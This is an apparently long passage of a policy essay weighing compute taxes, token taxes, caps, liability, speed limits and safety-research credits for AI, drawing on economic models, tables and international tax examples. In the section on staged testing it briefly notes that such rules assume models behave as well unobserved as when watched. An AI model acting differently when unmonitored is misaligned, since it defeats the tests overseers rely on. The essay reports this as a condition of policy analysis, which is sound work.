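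The hardest cases are those where serving customers and doing research involve the same kind of computing. The same model can write code for a bank, which is a customer, or for its developer's next experiment, which is research. Companies also use finished models to write training data for new ones. As models do more of the research themselves, inspectors would learn less from the type of computing and would have to look at what the answers were for. A single giant training run is much harder to pass off as serving customers, which is why Calero wants a separate limit on it.

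A company could also avoid the tax by splitting up. Under the schedule above, a developer using ten units owes $4 billion, but three sister companies using just over three units each would owe nothing. Tax offices often treat companies under common control as one, and this tax would need the same rule. That rule wouldn't cover independent companies that learn from one another's published research. Calero adds that a cap on each company holds back only the leaders, so their competitors catch up, and closer competition can make some risks worse.

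### Whether dearer compute makes developers safer

A tax on compute also raises the cost of safety research, which needs compute too. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model companies that compete to develop a powerful AI system. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a company's chance of winning, but a disaster hurts everyone.

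Whether higher compute prices make disaster more or less likely depends on what happens when a company increases its spending on performance and safety in the same proportion. If its system becomes less safe, because the extra performance creates dangers faster than the extra safety work removes them, higher compute prices make disaster less likely, but if its system becomes safer, they make disaster more likely. Economists would say that safety has negative returns to scale in the first case and positive returns in the second.

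In the model, performance is p = BXₚ^β, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are s = AXₛ^α / p^θ. Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute used for performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute, while θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When the companies are identical, a higher price for compute makes them safer only if θβ is greater than α.

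In the simplest case, α and β are both 0.5, so doubling the results of either performance or safety work takes four times the compute. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and a tax leads it to buy a quarter as much compute for each kind of work. Performance would halve, and the reduction in safety work would by itself halve the odds, but the weaker system would also be easier to make safe.

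| How fast safety gets harder (θ) | New odds | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

Companies in the full model needn't cut both kinds of spending equally. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve this model with algebra, so they computed the companies' best choices for many combinations of parameter values. The rule held in every case they tested, but they haven't proved it. Nobody knows the value of θ for real AI systems. In this model, people have a reason to favour more expensive compute if they expect control to become much harder as AI gets stronger, and a reason to oppose it if they expect safety methods to keep up.

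Under the model, it is also risky to give one company a small advantage, for example through a partial exemption, because its competitors may cut corners to keep up. A very large advantage is safer, because the leader can be careful and still win easily. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably do much better. Calero's higher cap for companies with an approved safety case applies the same idea.

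This model does not include time. The companies choose once, and neither governments nor outside researchers can use a delay to prepare. The model therefore omits the main benefit that supporters of pacing hope for, so its results are not enough to judge whether AI should be slowed.

### The case against compute taxes

The critics' strongest argument is that a slowdown would delay valuable productivity growth. ITIF points out that official forecasts put US productivity growth at only 1.4% a year until 2035, while rates often exceeded 3% in the 1960s, and it expects AI to close much of the gap. If AI raised growth from 1.4% to 3%, delaying that change by 4.6 months would leave the country about 0.6% poorer in every later year until growth slowed again. A supporter of pacing has to believe that the extra months are worth at least this much. Someone who fears a catastrophe may find that easy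 to accept, but the loss is serious for someone who mainly wants workers to have more time, since they would gain less than five months.

The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that governments tax cigarettes to discourage smoking, and that computing is not a similar vice. The same AI systems that automate office work also help with medical research, translation and engineering. This is a good reason to prefer a narrow tax to a broad one, but it doesn't rule out taxing a useful activity. Drivers, for example, pay fuel and carbon taxes even though driving is useful.

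The Reason Foundation also thinks supporters are overconfident about the future. Technologies that seem in hindsight to have spread quickly have usually spread step by step, and workers have had time to adapt. If that happens again, a tax that starts only when job losses or dangerous capabilities appear may never be needed. But the foundation is itself very confident that the costs of reducing AI use would "far eclipse" the benefits, though it estimates neither.

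Albrecht objects that taxes on capital often end up hurting workers. Investors put their money elsewhere, workers have less equipment to work with, and wages fall. The objection is most convincing for AI that makes people more productive. When AI replaces people, a tax can raise their pay. If software can do a job for $80, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that. A $10 tax on the software lets the person earn up to $90. Other people then pay more for the work, so the economy still loses overall.

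He also suggests that the right tax on compute might be negative, meaning a subsidy. One company's experience with AI can make chips and methods cheaper for others, and companies that aren't paid for such benefits will invest too little in producing them. Albrecht doesn't press the point far, because Nvidia itself may be the main beneficiary of experience with chips, and he distrusts arguments that invoke externalities for whatever policy someone likes. Sharing cheaper training methods may also make dangerous models cheaper to train.

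Albrecht's practical objection is harder to answer. A legislature would have to decide whether a video game, a phone's autocorrect or a weather forecast counts as taxable computing. Companies would relabel their work to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Lobbyists would ask for exemptions for medicine, climate research and defence. A tax limited to the R&D compute of a few very large developers would avoid taxing phones and video games, but it would still depend on distinguishing compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

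ITIF doubts that workers need the extra time. It estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, and expects cheaper goods to create demand for new work. Even if ITIF is right about the long run, this is little evidence of how quickly the people in those jobs would find others. ITIF proposes helping them with training and better unemployment insurance. Albrecht favours the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's suggestion of ending the tax code's bias towards machines before creating a new tax on them. Ending that bias would itself slow automation a little.

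## Catastrophic risk: taxes, caps and liability compared

In 2023, two entrants in an AI governance hackathon proposed taxing the data that developers use to train AI models. They wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, because they feared it might threaten human survival. A reader of the proposal objected that the danger may not grow in proportion to the quantity the government taxes. The same objection applies to a tax on research compute.

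### A tax on training data

The proposed tax equals the amount of training data times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) times a fixed rate. A program that counts the most common words on the internet uses a lot of data but has almost no parameters, so its developer would owe very little. A developer that trains an existing model further would pay only for the additional training.

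The proposal's main example is a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 45 trillion bytes of text. The proposal sets the rate so that the tax on this model is $1 billion, about 200 times what it cost to train. At the same rate, the tax on a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 billion bytes of images would be 73 cents. Parameters multiplied by data also roughly measures the compute needed for training, so the tax is close to a tax on training compute.

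The reader compared the tax with a carbon tax, which can charge everyone the same rate because each tonne emitted does the same harm. But the first company to train a model at a new level of capability adds a lot of risk, and companies that later train similar models add less. Under the AI tax, if ten companies train models the size of GPT-3, each owes $1 billion, even if the first caused most of the danger.

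The reader suggested taxing only models with at least 30% as many parameters as the largest existing one, at a rate that rises with size. But they preferred requiring developers to get an international body's permission to train the most powerful models. Taxes suit situations where billions of people make separate decisions, but probably fewer than five companies could win a race to general AI.

The objection is strong, but it understates the danger from followers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of training a stronger AI model from the danger of having one in use, which adds up month by month. A second company's model adds to the danger from use even if it is no more capable than the first. In one version of Gan's theoretical model, each company also races harder when it has more rivals. In another, each may slow down, but the total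 risk still rises.

### When to fix the price and when to fix the quantity

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked when a government should tax an activity and when it should limit the amount directly. If the government knew all the costs and benefits, either method would give the same result. In practice it has to guess how much reducing the activity will cost. A tax then leaves the quantity uncertain and a cap leaves the cost uncertain, as with carbon, so the choice depends on whether getting the quantity wrong or getting the cost wrong would do more harm.

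Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would be efficient, but it might attract too few planes, in which case people would die. The order is better because the number of flights matters so much.

His formula for the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

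Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

where σ² measures how far the government may have misjudged the cost of restraint. C″ is the rate at which each further unit of restraint becomes more expensive. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of a further unit changes, and it is negative because restraint prevents the worst harm first. A tax is better if Δ is positive, which happens when the cost of restraint changes faster than the harm does. A cap is better when the harm changes faster.

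Suppose a regulator thinks a company should use 10 units of research compute. It can cap use at 10 units or charge a tax of $1 billion per unit, which it expects to have the same effect. Each further unit is worth $0.1 billion less to the company than the one before. But the regulator may have underestimated or overestimated the value of every unit by $0.3 billion. If it underestimated, the company uses 13 units under the tax. The table shows the effect of the three extra units if the harm from one more unit is $1 billion at 10 units and rises as use increases.

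| Rise in harm with each further unit | Company's gain before tax | Extra harm | Result of the tax compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $3.45 billion | $4.35 billion | $0.90 billion worse |
| $0.02 billion | $3.45 billion | $3.09 billion | $0.36 billion better |

If the regulator overestimated the value, the company uses only 7 units under the tax, and the differences are the same. The formula gives these differences directly. For the top row, σ² is 0.09, C″ is 0.1 and B″ is −0.3, so Δ is −0.9.

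A steep rise in catastrophic harm near a dangerous threshold is a reason to use a cap only if the regulator has some idea where the threshold is. Suppose a $20 billion disaster happens once a company passes some level of compute, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 25 units. Each unit in that range then adds a 5% chance of disaster, or $1 billion of expected harm. Because the expected harm per unit is constant across that range, a tax of $1 billion per unit is better than a cap by Weitzman's rule.

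A more reliable argument for a cap is that a breakthrough could make AI compute both more valuable and more dangerous. Weitzman assumed instead that mistakes about costs and mistakes about benefits are unrelated. If the extra $0.3 billion of value per unit came with an extra $0.3 billion of harm, 10 units would still be the right amount, but the tax would let the company use 13. The cap would then be better even if harm rose slowly.

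A single country may also choose differently from the world. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) concludes that a government that interacts with others should apply the original rule to its own costs and benefits, if the uncertainties in different places are unrelated. If a country bears only a quarter of the harm in the top row of the table, the harm it counts rises by $0.075 billion per unit, while the cost of restraint rises by $0.1 billion. The country would therefore choose a tax, although a cap would be better for the world.

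### A limit on risk

A government could also cap risk directly rather than compute. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting each leading company incur no more than a 1% existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both such a limit and a development delay of no more than a year.

Whether the regulator can keep all its promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the last model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection. If a company devoted all its compute to safety, it could halve the danger every 2.9 months and bring it down to the limit after about 17 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so a year's delay gives the company 30 months for development and safety work together. If safety research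 were half as productive, the safety work alone would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

A cap on risk leaves the delay uncertain, a fixed division of compute leaves the risk uncertain, and a tax on research leaves both uncertain. Under one policy that Gan constructs, the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet both of its guarantees. But the 75% comes from an AI Futures Project example, and no one can reliably check whether a company's monthly risk is 1% or 5%.

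### Waiting to find out whether AI is dangerous

All these calculations need an estimate of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study what to do while people are still learning whether a new technology is dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy decides when to switch to the technology. A disaster may be coming, and if it strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

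In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The probability that it is dangerous therefore falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. If disaster struck, half of the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to switch back, and would suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. The best policy is to begin adoption in the least dangerous sectors and speed it up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

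In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and the damage lasts. And when growth is fast, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. But if the possible damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

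Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this in a given sector is

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

where μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ the rate at which it would arrive and η the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage to society is δ and the company's own share is γ, both relative to output Q. The discount rate is ρ, and the technology grows at rate g.

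If society would lose three times a sector's output in a disaster and the company would lose an amount equal to that output, the example's numbers give a starting tax of 71% of output at the lower growth rate. The tax falls to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. These rates are far above the 10% or less in the main models of worker adjustment. But at the higher growth rate the starting tax would be 500%, so the formula is too sensitive to the growth rate to give a government a usable tax rate.

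A single tax rate for every sector may also fail. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. A hospital would bear much of the damage from its own errors, so it is already cautious. A uniform tax delays adoption by both, but the platform still adopts AI before the hospital. The tax gives the best result only if the companies that pose more risk to society also face more risk themselves.

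Taxing each sector at its own rate would solve this, but the government would need to know the damage in each. Acemoglu and Lensman instead suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved reasonably safe, while letting the others use it. They find that combining this ban with a uniform tax works better than either alone.

### When people learn by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this assumption matters a great deal, because if harms come to light only through use, slowing adoption also slows the learning that is supposed to justify the delay.

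Suppose AI would bring $100 billion of benefits in each of two periods if everyone used it, but there is a 35% chance that it also does $300 billion of harm in each period. The expected loss from using it is $5 billion per period. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a real danger in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI. The table gives the expected value over both periods, with the second period's value discounted by 10%. In the last row, a laboratory test has a 46% chance of discovering a real danger, the same as if 46% of the economy used AI.

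| First period | AI can be withdrawn | AI can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses AI | +$53.5 billion | −$9.5 billion |
| 46% of the economy uses AI | +$22.2 billion | +$8.8 billion |
| Nobody uses AI, but laboratories test it | +$24.5 billion | +$24.5 billion |

If a government can withdraw AI, using it everywhere is worth the initial loss because the government learns whether to continue. If it can't, a partial launch is better than a full one, and laboratory testing is better still. Gans expects testing to work well for familiar products such as medicines, and less well where people change their behaviour. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave over several years.

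Gans's argument that people learn about AI's harms by using it is weakest for catastrophes, because people can learn from a harm only if they can recover from it. He is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. For these smaller harms, his argument counts against a broad tax on deployment. Exempting small trials from the tax would preserve most of the learning at little risk.

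### Charging developers before or after the harm

Liability is the main alternative to a tax or cap. Courts make a developer pay for harm after it happens, so nobody has to define a token or estimate the risk in advance. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to avoid causing it by slowing down, testing more or spending more on safety.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies charges for actual damage, which give developers much the same incentive as liability. These charges work if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but fail if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a product would earn $400 million but might do $10 billion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 10%, so it expects $1 billion of damage and wants to stop the release. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to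 pay $100 million and releases the product.

Bankruptcy weakens liability further. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. Compulsory insurance would help because the insurer would charge for the risk in advance. But insurers can also run out of money, and no court could compensate anyone for human extinction.

A tax set in advance relies on the regulator's estimate, so a $1 billion tax would stop the release in the example. But developers usually test a product before deciding whether to sell it widely, and an optimistic developer also runs too large a test, because it expects good results and so values the test more than society does. In one case of the model, a developer that values what it learns from a test twice as highly, relative to the cost, tests the product on four times as many people.

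A regulator could correct this by taxing each developer according to its beliefs, if it knew them. Pessimistic developers need less discouragement, so they would pay a lower tax. Every developer would then claim to be pessimistic. Without knowing their beliefs, the regulator can set only an average tax for the test stage, which is too low for some developers and too high for others.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend rules for both stages instead. If the risk is high enough, the regulator sets the size of the test. After seeing the results, it either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because a developer that is more optimistic than society will always run the largest test allowed. The British financial regulator has used a similar system for new financial products since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed.

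A tax could have the same effect if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved plan, but that amounts to a ban enforced by the tax office. The approach also depends on the tests not causing a catastrophe themselves, and on models behaving as well when they are unobserved as when they are being watched.

### A speed limit with no tax below it

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a company chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology, and it can't reverse what it has done. It learns by doing, as it expands the technology, and by waiting. Some side effects may become visible only after many people have used the technology for long enough, so neither can fully replace the other.

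The company in this model knows at least as much as the regulator and has different interests. It may ignore some of the harm to others, or gain more than society does if the technology succeeds. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how far their interests differ. It can choose a tax on each unit, a tax that rises with scale, a fixed cap or a cap that changes over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome for society, whatever the company knows and wants.

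The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it controlled the company and had only its own information. It sets the limit at that speed and charges nothing below it, and the company can always expand more slowly. For example, the regulator might allow a developer to serve 10 million people this year and 50 million next year, but keep the limit at 10 million if a serious problem appears.

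The proof starts with a company that knows exactly what the regulator knows. In that case the regulator can't do better than its preferred path, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that path. The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit never gives less than that value.

A company subject to the limit can depart from the regulator's path only by expanding more slowly. Suppose success is worth $100 million to both the company and society, while failure costs society $300 million and the company $50 million. Expanding is then worthwhile for society only if the chance of failure is below 25%, but it is worthwhile for the company up to 67%. If the company holds back, it must have information that puts the chance of failure above 67%, so waiting is also better for society. The full proof extends this to many periods, in which a company may also wait because it hopes to learn more.

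A tax without a limit can't give the same guarantee, because some companies will be optimistic enough to pay it and expand too far. A tax below the limit makes a company expand too little if the company has no special information and the regulator's path is right. The regulator could pay companies a bonus for reaching the limit without weakening the guarantee, but the bonus would discourage a company from stopping when it found bad news.

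A regulator would later want to cancel such a bonus, because it would rather have the company stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, of the rules with the best guarantee, only the speed limit is one that a regulator would never want to replace in this way. Companies don't have to take the regulator's promises on trust, because it has no reason to break them. This is an advantage over a temporary automation tax, which later governments would be tempted to extend.

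The basic model is about learning, but the result still holds if society can use the extra time to make the technology safer, for example through research or new laws. The regulator chooses a slower path if the extra time improves safety enough.

The guarantee holds whatever the company knows or wants, but it does not protect society from a regulator that misjudges the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure the level of the technology as a single number. If the regulator has good information about what companies believe, a rule with a tax could do better on average, though its worst case would be worse.

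### When several developers race

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has only one company and no rival country. In Gan's racing model, three American companies compete to be first. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If only one company slows down, the others slow down only partially, and most of the benefit is lost.

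The companies race because each wants the commercial prize for being first and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing the prize alone would close more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Because the two reasons reinforce each other, a well-designed tax could also close much of the gap with the prize still in place. Gan's averages imply that it would close about 60% if it made each company count the danger to its rivals.

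That result is encouraging for a tax, but the calculation assumes the government can measure the danger correctly. It also includes only the companies' own losses, not the harm to everyone else. Gan chose the strength of the competition to match the assumed 18-month race, so the percentages illustrate the argument and shouldn't guide a tax rate.

In Gan's model, voluntary safety audits may reduce the danger, but they don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from getting ahead. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

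### Tax incentives for safety research

Governments can also use the tax system to change what AI companies spend money on. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, argue that developers keep the rewards of powerful models while the public bears much of the harm. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* gives the abstract of their article, which proposes four changes:

- tax credits for basic and applied research on AI safety
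- tax credits for customers who buy safe AI products
- tax penalties that increase for companies that don't comply
- public safety research funded by the penalties

Most of this builds on the research and development credits that governments already give. Jensen and colleagues' model of competing developers also suggested that rewards for safety would work better than a general change in the price of compute.

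A tax credit for safety research, like a credit for keeping workers, partly pays for what companies would have done anyway. If a company that planned to spend $90 million spends $100 million because of a 20% credit, the government gives up $20 million in tax to get $10 million of extra research. Companies would also have a reason to label ordinary product work as safety research. The two are hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

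A credit for safety spending doesn't slow AI unless the penalties do, and safety spending without a slowdown may not be enough. In Gan's racing model, companies at first devote 5% of their compute to safety. Requiring them all to devote 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. The gain is limited partly because Gan assumes that five times as much safety compute speeds up learning by only about 60%. If extra money speeds up safety research more than that, the case for credits is stronger.

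Credits would be most useful during a slowdown. A cap on capability research frees people and compute, and a credit gives companies a reason to move them into safety research rather than into winning more customers. Penalties could fund part of the credit, though they would raise little money if companies obeyed the rules.

### Combining a tax with a cap or liability

How well a legal cap deters companies depends on the penalty for breaking it. If a company expects to gain $5 billion from a forbidden training run and the fine is $1 billion, the cap works like a $1 billion tax, and the company will pay it. To prevent the run, the regulator needs either the power to stop it or a fine larger than anything the company could gain.

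Below the cap, a tax makes sense for harms that are known and grow steadily with use, such as the cost of helping displaced workers. It is harder to justify for dangers that nobody yet understands, because it also discourages the use that the regulator considers worth the risk. Calero's plan to combine a rising tax on research compute with a cap conflicts with Koh and Sanguanmoo's result on this point. A supporter of Calero's plan could reply that the speed-limit model leaves out the race between companies, in which a tax weakens each one's reason to get ahead.

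The tax would also give the regulator information. If companies keep buying research compute at twice its normal price, they expect large gains from it. The regulator may then have reason to relax the cap, if the gains come from useful products, or to look more closely at what the companies have discovered.

A tax can supplement liability by charging a company in advance for the expected damage it couldn't pay for. For the company worth $100 billion whose product has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so under liability alone it would expect to pay only $1 billion. An advance tax of $9 billion would make up the difference. The tax would also limit the effect of the company underestimating the risk. If it put the chance at 0.1%, it would expect to pay $100 million in damages, but it would still owe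 the $9 billion tax.

For the largest dangers, this calculation produces taxes that no company would pay. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a 1% chance of losing a year's output would mean a tax of over $1 trillion on one decision. A government that believed this estimate would do better to forbid the project until the risk fell.

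## Definitions, avoidance and competition between countries across the cases

How much a tax slows an activity depends on what people can do instead of paying it. They can relabel the activity so the legal definition no longer covers it, or move it somewhere the tax doesn't apply. The table compares the main cases, and its third column lists what the government cares about but can't easily measure.

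| Case | Tax base | What it stands in for | How firms can relabel it | How it can move | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot or automation tax | Robots, or workers replaced | Lost jobs and wages | As ordinary machines or software | Factories abroad | Untried; most models favour 10% or less |
| South Korea's credit cut | Automation equipment | Fairer taxes, not slower automation | Little scope | Factories abroad | About 30% fewer robots a year, probably too high |
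| Carbon prices | Fuel or emissions | Climate damage | Little scope | Imports, plants elsewhere | Emissions down 7% to 10%, output often unchanged |
| Sweden's share tax | Swedish brokers' services | Unproductive trading | Little need | London brokers | Half of trading in London by 1990 |
| Sweden's bond tax | Listed bonds and futures | Unproductive trading | As forwards or untaxed notes | Little need | 3% of forecast revenue |
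| British stamp duty | Legal ownership of shares | Revenue | As receipts or derivatives | Hardly at all | Has lasted since 1694 |
| Token tax | Tokens, or their price | Lost jobs | Longer tokens, in-house models | Foreign sellers | Untried |
| US chip tariff | Imported chips | Dependence on foreign factories | As exempt uses | Data centres abroad | Too many exemptions to tell |
| Research compute tax | Compute for experiments and training | Dangerous capabilities | As customer service | Laboratories abroad | Untried |

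The tax bases that are hardest to avoid are often poor measures of the harm. A data centre's metered electricity use is hard to falsify, but it doesn't show what the chips are doing. Research compute is closer to people's concerns about catastrophic risk, but it is the easiest of the AI tax bases to disguise.

Widening the definition of taxed computing doesn't prevent avoidance by itself. If a government taxes every kind of computing, firms gain nothing by relabelling it, but they have more reason to do it abroad.

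### Buying AI from another country

A language model's answer is usually a few kilobytes of text and can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. Many suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can sometimes switch suppliers by changing the web address, API key and model name. Testing the new model takes longer, and a bank or hospital may not be allowed to send its data abroad.

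The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose depends on where the customer is, not where the computers are, so an American company that served a customer in Ohio from a data centre in Brazil would still owe the American tax. Customers could then avoid the tax only by buying from a foreign seller that ignores it or by running a model in-house instead of buying tokens.

Faivre and Cen expect companies to respond to a tax on bought AI services by developing their own. A tax on rented computing would encourage large firms to build data centres. A government could also tax a firm's use of its own data centre, but only with a per-unit tax, because the firm doesn't charge itself a price. As Faivre and Cen suggest, companies for which AI is only a tool probably won't develop a model from scratch if the rate is low, but they can instead download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters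 anyone can use.

### How open-weight models limit the tax

Running an open-weight model in-house is cheap only if the hardware is busy. In the earlier example, each chip cost about $1.26 an hour, so an eight-chip server costs about $10 an hour. Suppose the server can produce 10 million tokens an hour, and a commercial model of similar quality costs $10 per million tokens. The table excludes staff costs.

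| Share of time the server is busy | Cost per million tokens | Tax at which running it in-house is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | Already cheaper without a tax |
| 10% | $10.00 | Any tax |
| 8% | $12.50 | Above 25% |
| 5% | $20.00 | Above 100% |

Small firms with occasional questions would therefore stay with a commercial supplier even if the tax rate were high, while a company that automates a large call centre might leave at a low rate. This is awkward for a tax meant to slow job losses, because the heaviest users can avoid it most easily. Small firms could also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which keeps its servers busy by sharing them among many customers. They would avoid the tax this way only if the host is abroad or the law exempts open-weight models, as Mark Cuban's proposal would.

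Open-weight models also lag behind the best closed ones, and this lag limits how long a tax can delay adoption. Suppose the price of a given capability falls by a factor g each year, and an untaxed open-weight model offers the same capability L years after the closed one, at the price the closed one charged when it was new and with prices falling at the same rate afterwards. At any moment, the open model then costs g^L times as much as the closed one before tax. A tax τ keeps the closed model cheaper only if

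1 + τ < g^L

At a higher rate, customers switch to the open model. The longest delay the tax can cause is L years, however high the rate.

| Yearly fall in price | Highest rate, 3-month lag | Highest rate, 6-month lag | Highest rate, 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 19% | 41% | 100% |
| To a third | 32% | 73% | 200% |
| To a tenth | 78% | 216% | 900% |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that is still roughly right, a tax that misses open-weight models can delay adoption by up to about three months. That is slightly less than the delay from a 25% tax if prices halved every year and nobody could switch. If switching is as inconvenient as paying 25% more, the limit in the first row rises from 19% to 49%, and the longest delay rises to almost seven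 months. Benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities, since a model can match another on a benchmark and still be less reliable at real work.

Governments could sustain a higher rate if the tax also covered open-weight models. A company that hosts these models has customers and invoices, so a tax office can treat it like any other seller. Companies that run models on their own machines are harder to find, so Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that can report how its owner uses it. Neither exists yet on the necessary scale.

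### Smuggled chips and foreign data centres

Companies already move AI computing abroad to get around government restrictions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips they couldn't buy at home. An American company could rent computing abroad in the same way to avoid a tax on domestic computing. ITIF reports that AI firms are looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico because of opposition to data centres in the United States, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub.

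New data centres take years to plan, build and connect to the grid, so this leakage would start slowly, as it did when Swedish share trading moved to London. Renting existing capacity is quicker, but the supply is limited.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

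These smugglers were evading a ban, and their customers could pay a lot for chips that were otherwise unavailable. Evading a 25% tariff on a $30,000 chip saves at most $7,500, and the owner would have to hide a working data centre from the tax office, or at least hide how the chips got there. Smuggling is therefore unlikely to undermine a modest chip tax inside the United States. It matters more for an international agreement with hard limits on compute, because a country outside the agreement could buy chips from smugglers inside it.

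### Digital services taxes and American threats

Governments have already fought over a tax very similar to a token tax. A digital services tax takes a share of what large internet companies earn from users in a country, even if the company has no office there. Econofact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* counted 19 countries with such a tax in December 2025 and another 21 that had proposed one. France's takes 3% from companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and French revenue of at least €25 million. These thresholds exempt almost every French company, but not Google, Amazon or Meta.

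CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) lists the revenue from these taxes in five European countries, converted to dollars. CCIA represents some of the companies that pay them, but most of its figures come from official sources.

| Country | Rate | Revenue in 2021 | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | $521 million | $1,245 million |
| France | 3% | $433 million | $875 million |
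| Italy | 3% | $283 million | $720 million |
| Spain | 3% | $270 million | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | $95 million | $155 million |

Total revenue in these countries more than doubled in four years, so large companies didn't avoid the tax by moving their servers or leaving. This is good evidence that a tax on sales to local users can stay in place, though only at rates of 2% to 5%. A company with very low costs per user will accept a small tax rather than give up a rich market.

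The evidence on whether digital services taxes raise prices is mixed. If serving one more customer costs nothing, a tax on revenue doesn't change the most profitable price, because the company keeps the same share of whatever it earns. Facebook may be close to this case, according to Econofact. But Michel writes in *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse* that Google adds surcharges close to the tax rates and that Amazon has raised its fees to sellers.

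Each answer costs an AI company money because it uses chips and electricity. Suppose a company without close competitors charges $10 for a service that costs it $4 to provide. A 3% tax on revenue affects its pricing as if that cost had risen to $4.12. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the most profitable new price is only $10.06, so customers bear 6 cents of a 30-cent tax. Companies facing stronger competition would pass more of the tax on to customers. A tax on AI revenue might therefore be easy to collect but do little to slow AI use.

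The main threat to digital services taxes has been American retaliation. Canada planned a 3% tax, and President Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025. Canada promised within days to withdraw the tax, and parliament repealed it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026) adds that India dropped its tax on digital advertising and that Malaysia agreed not to tax American social media platforms.

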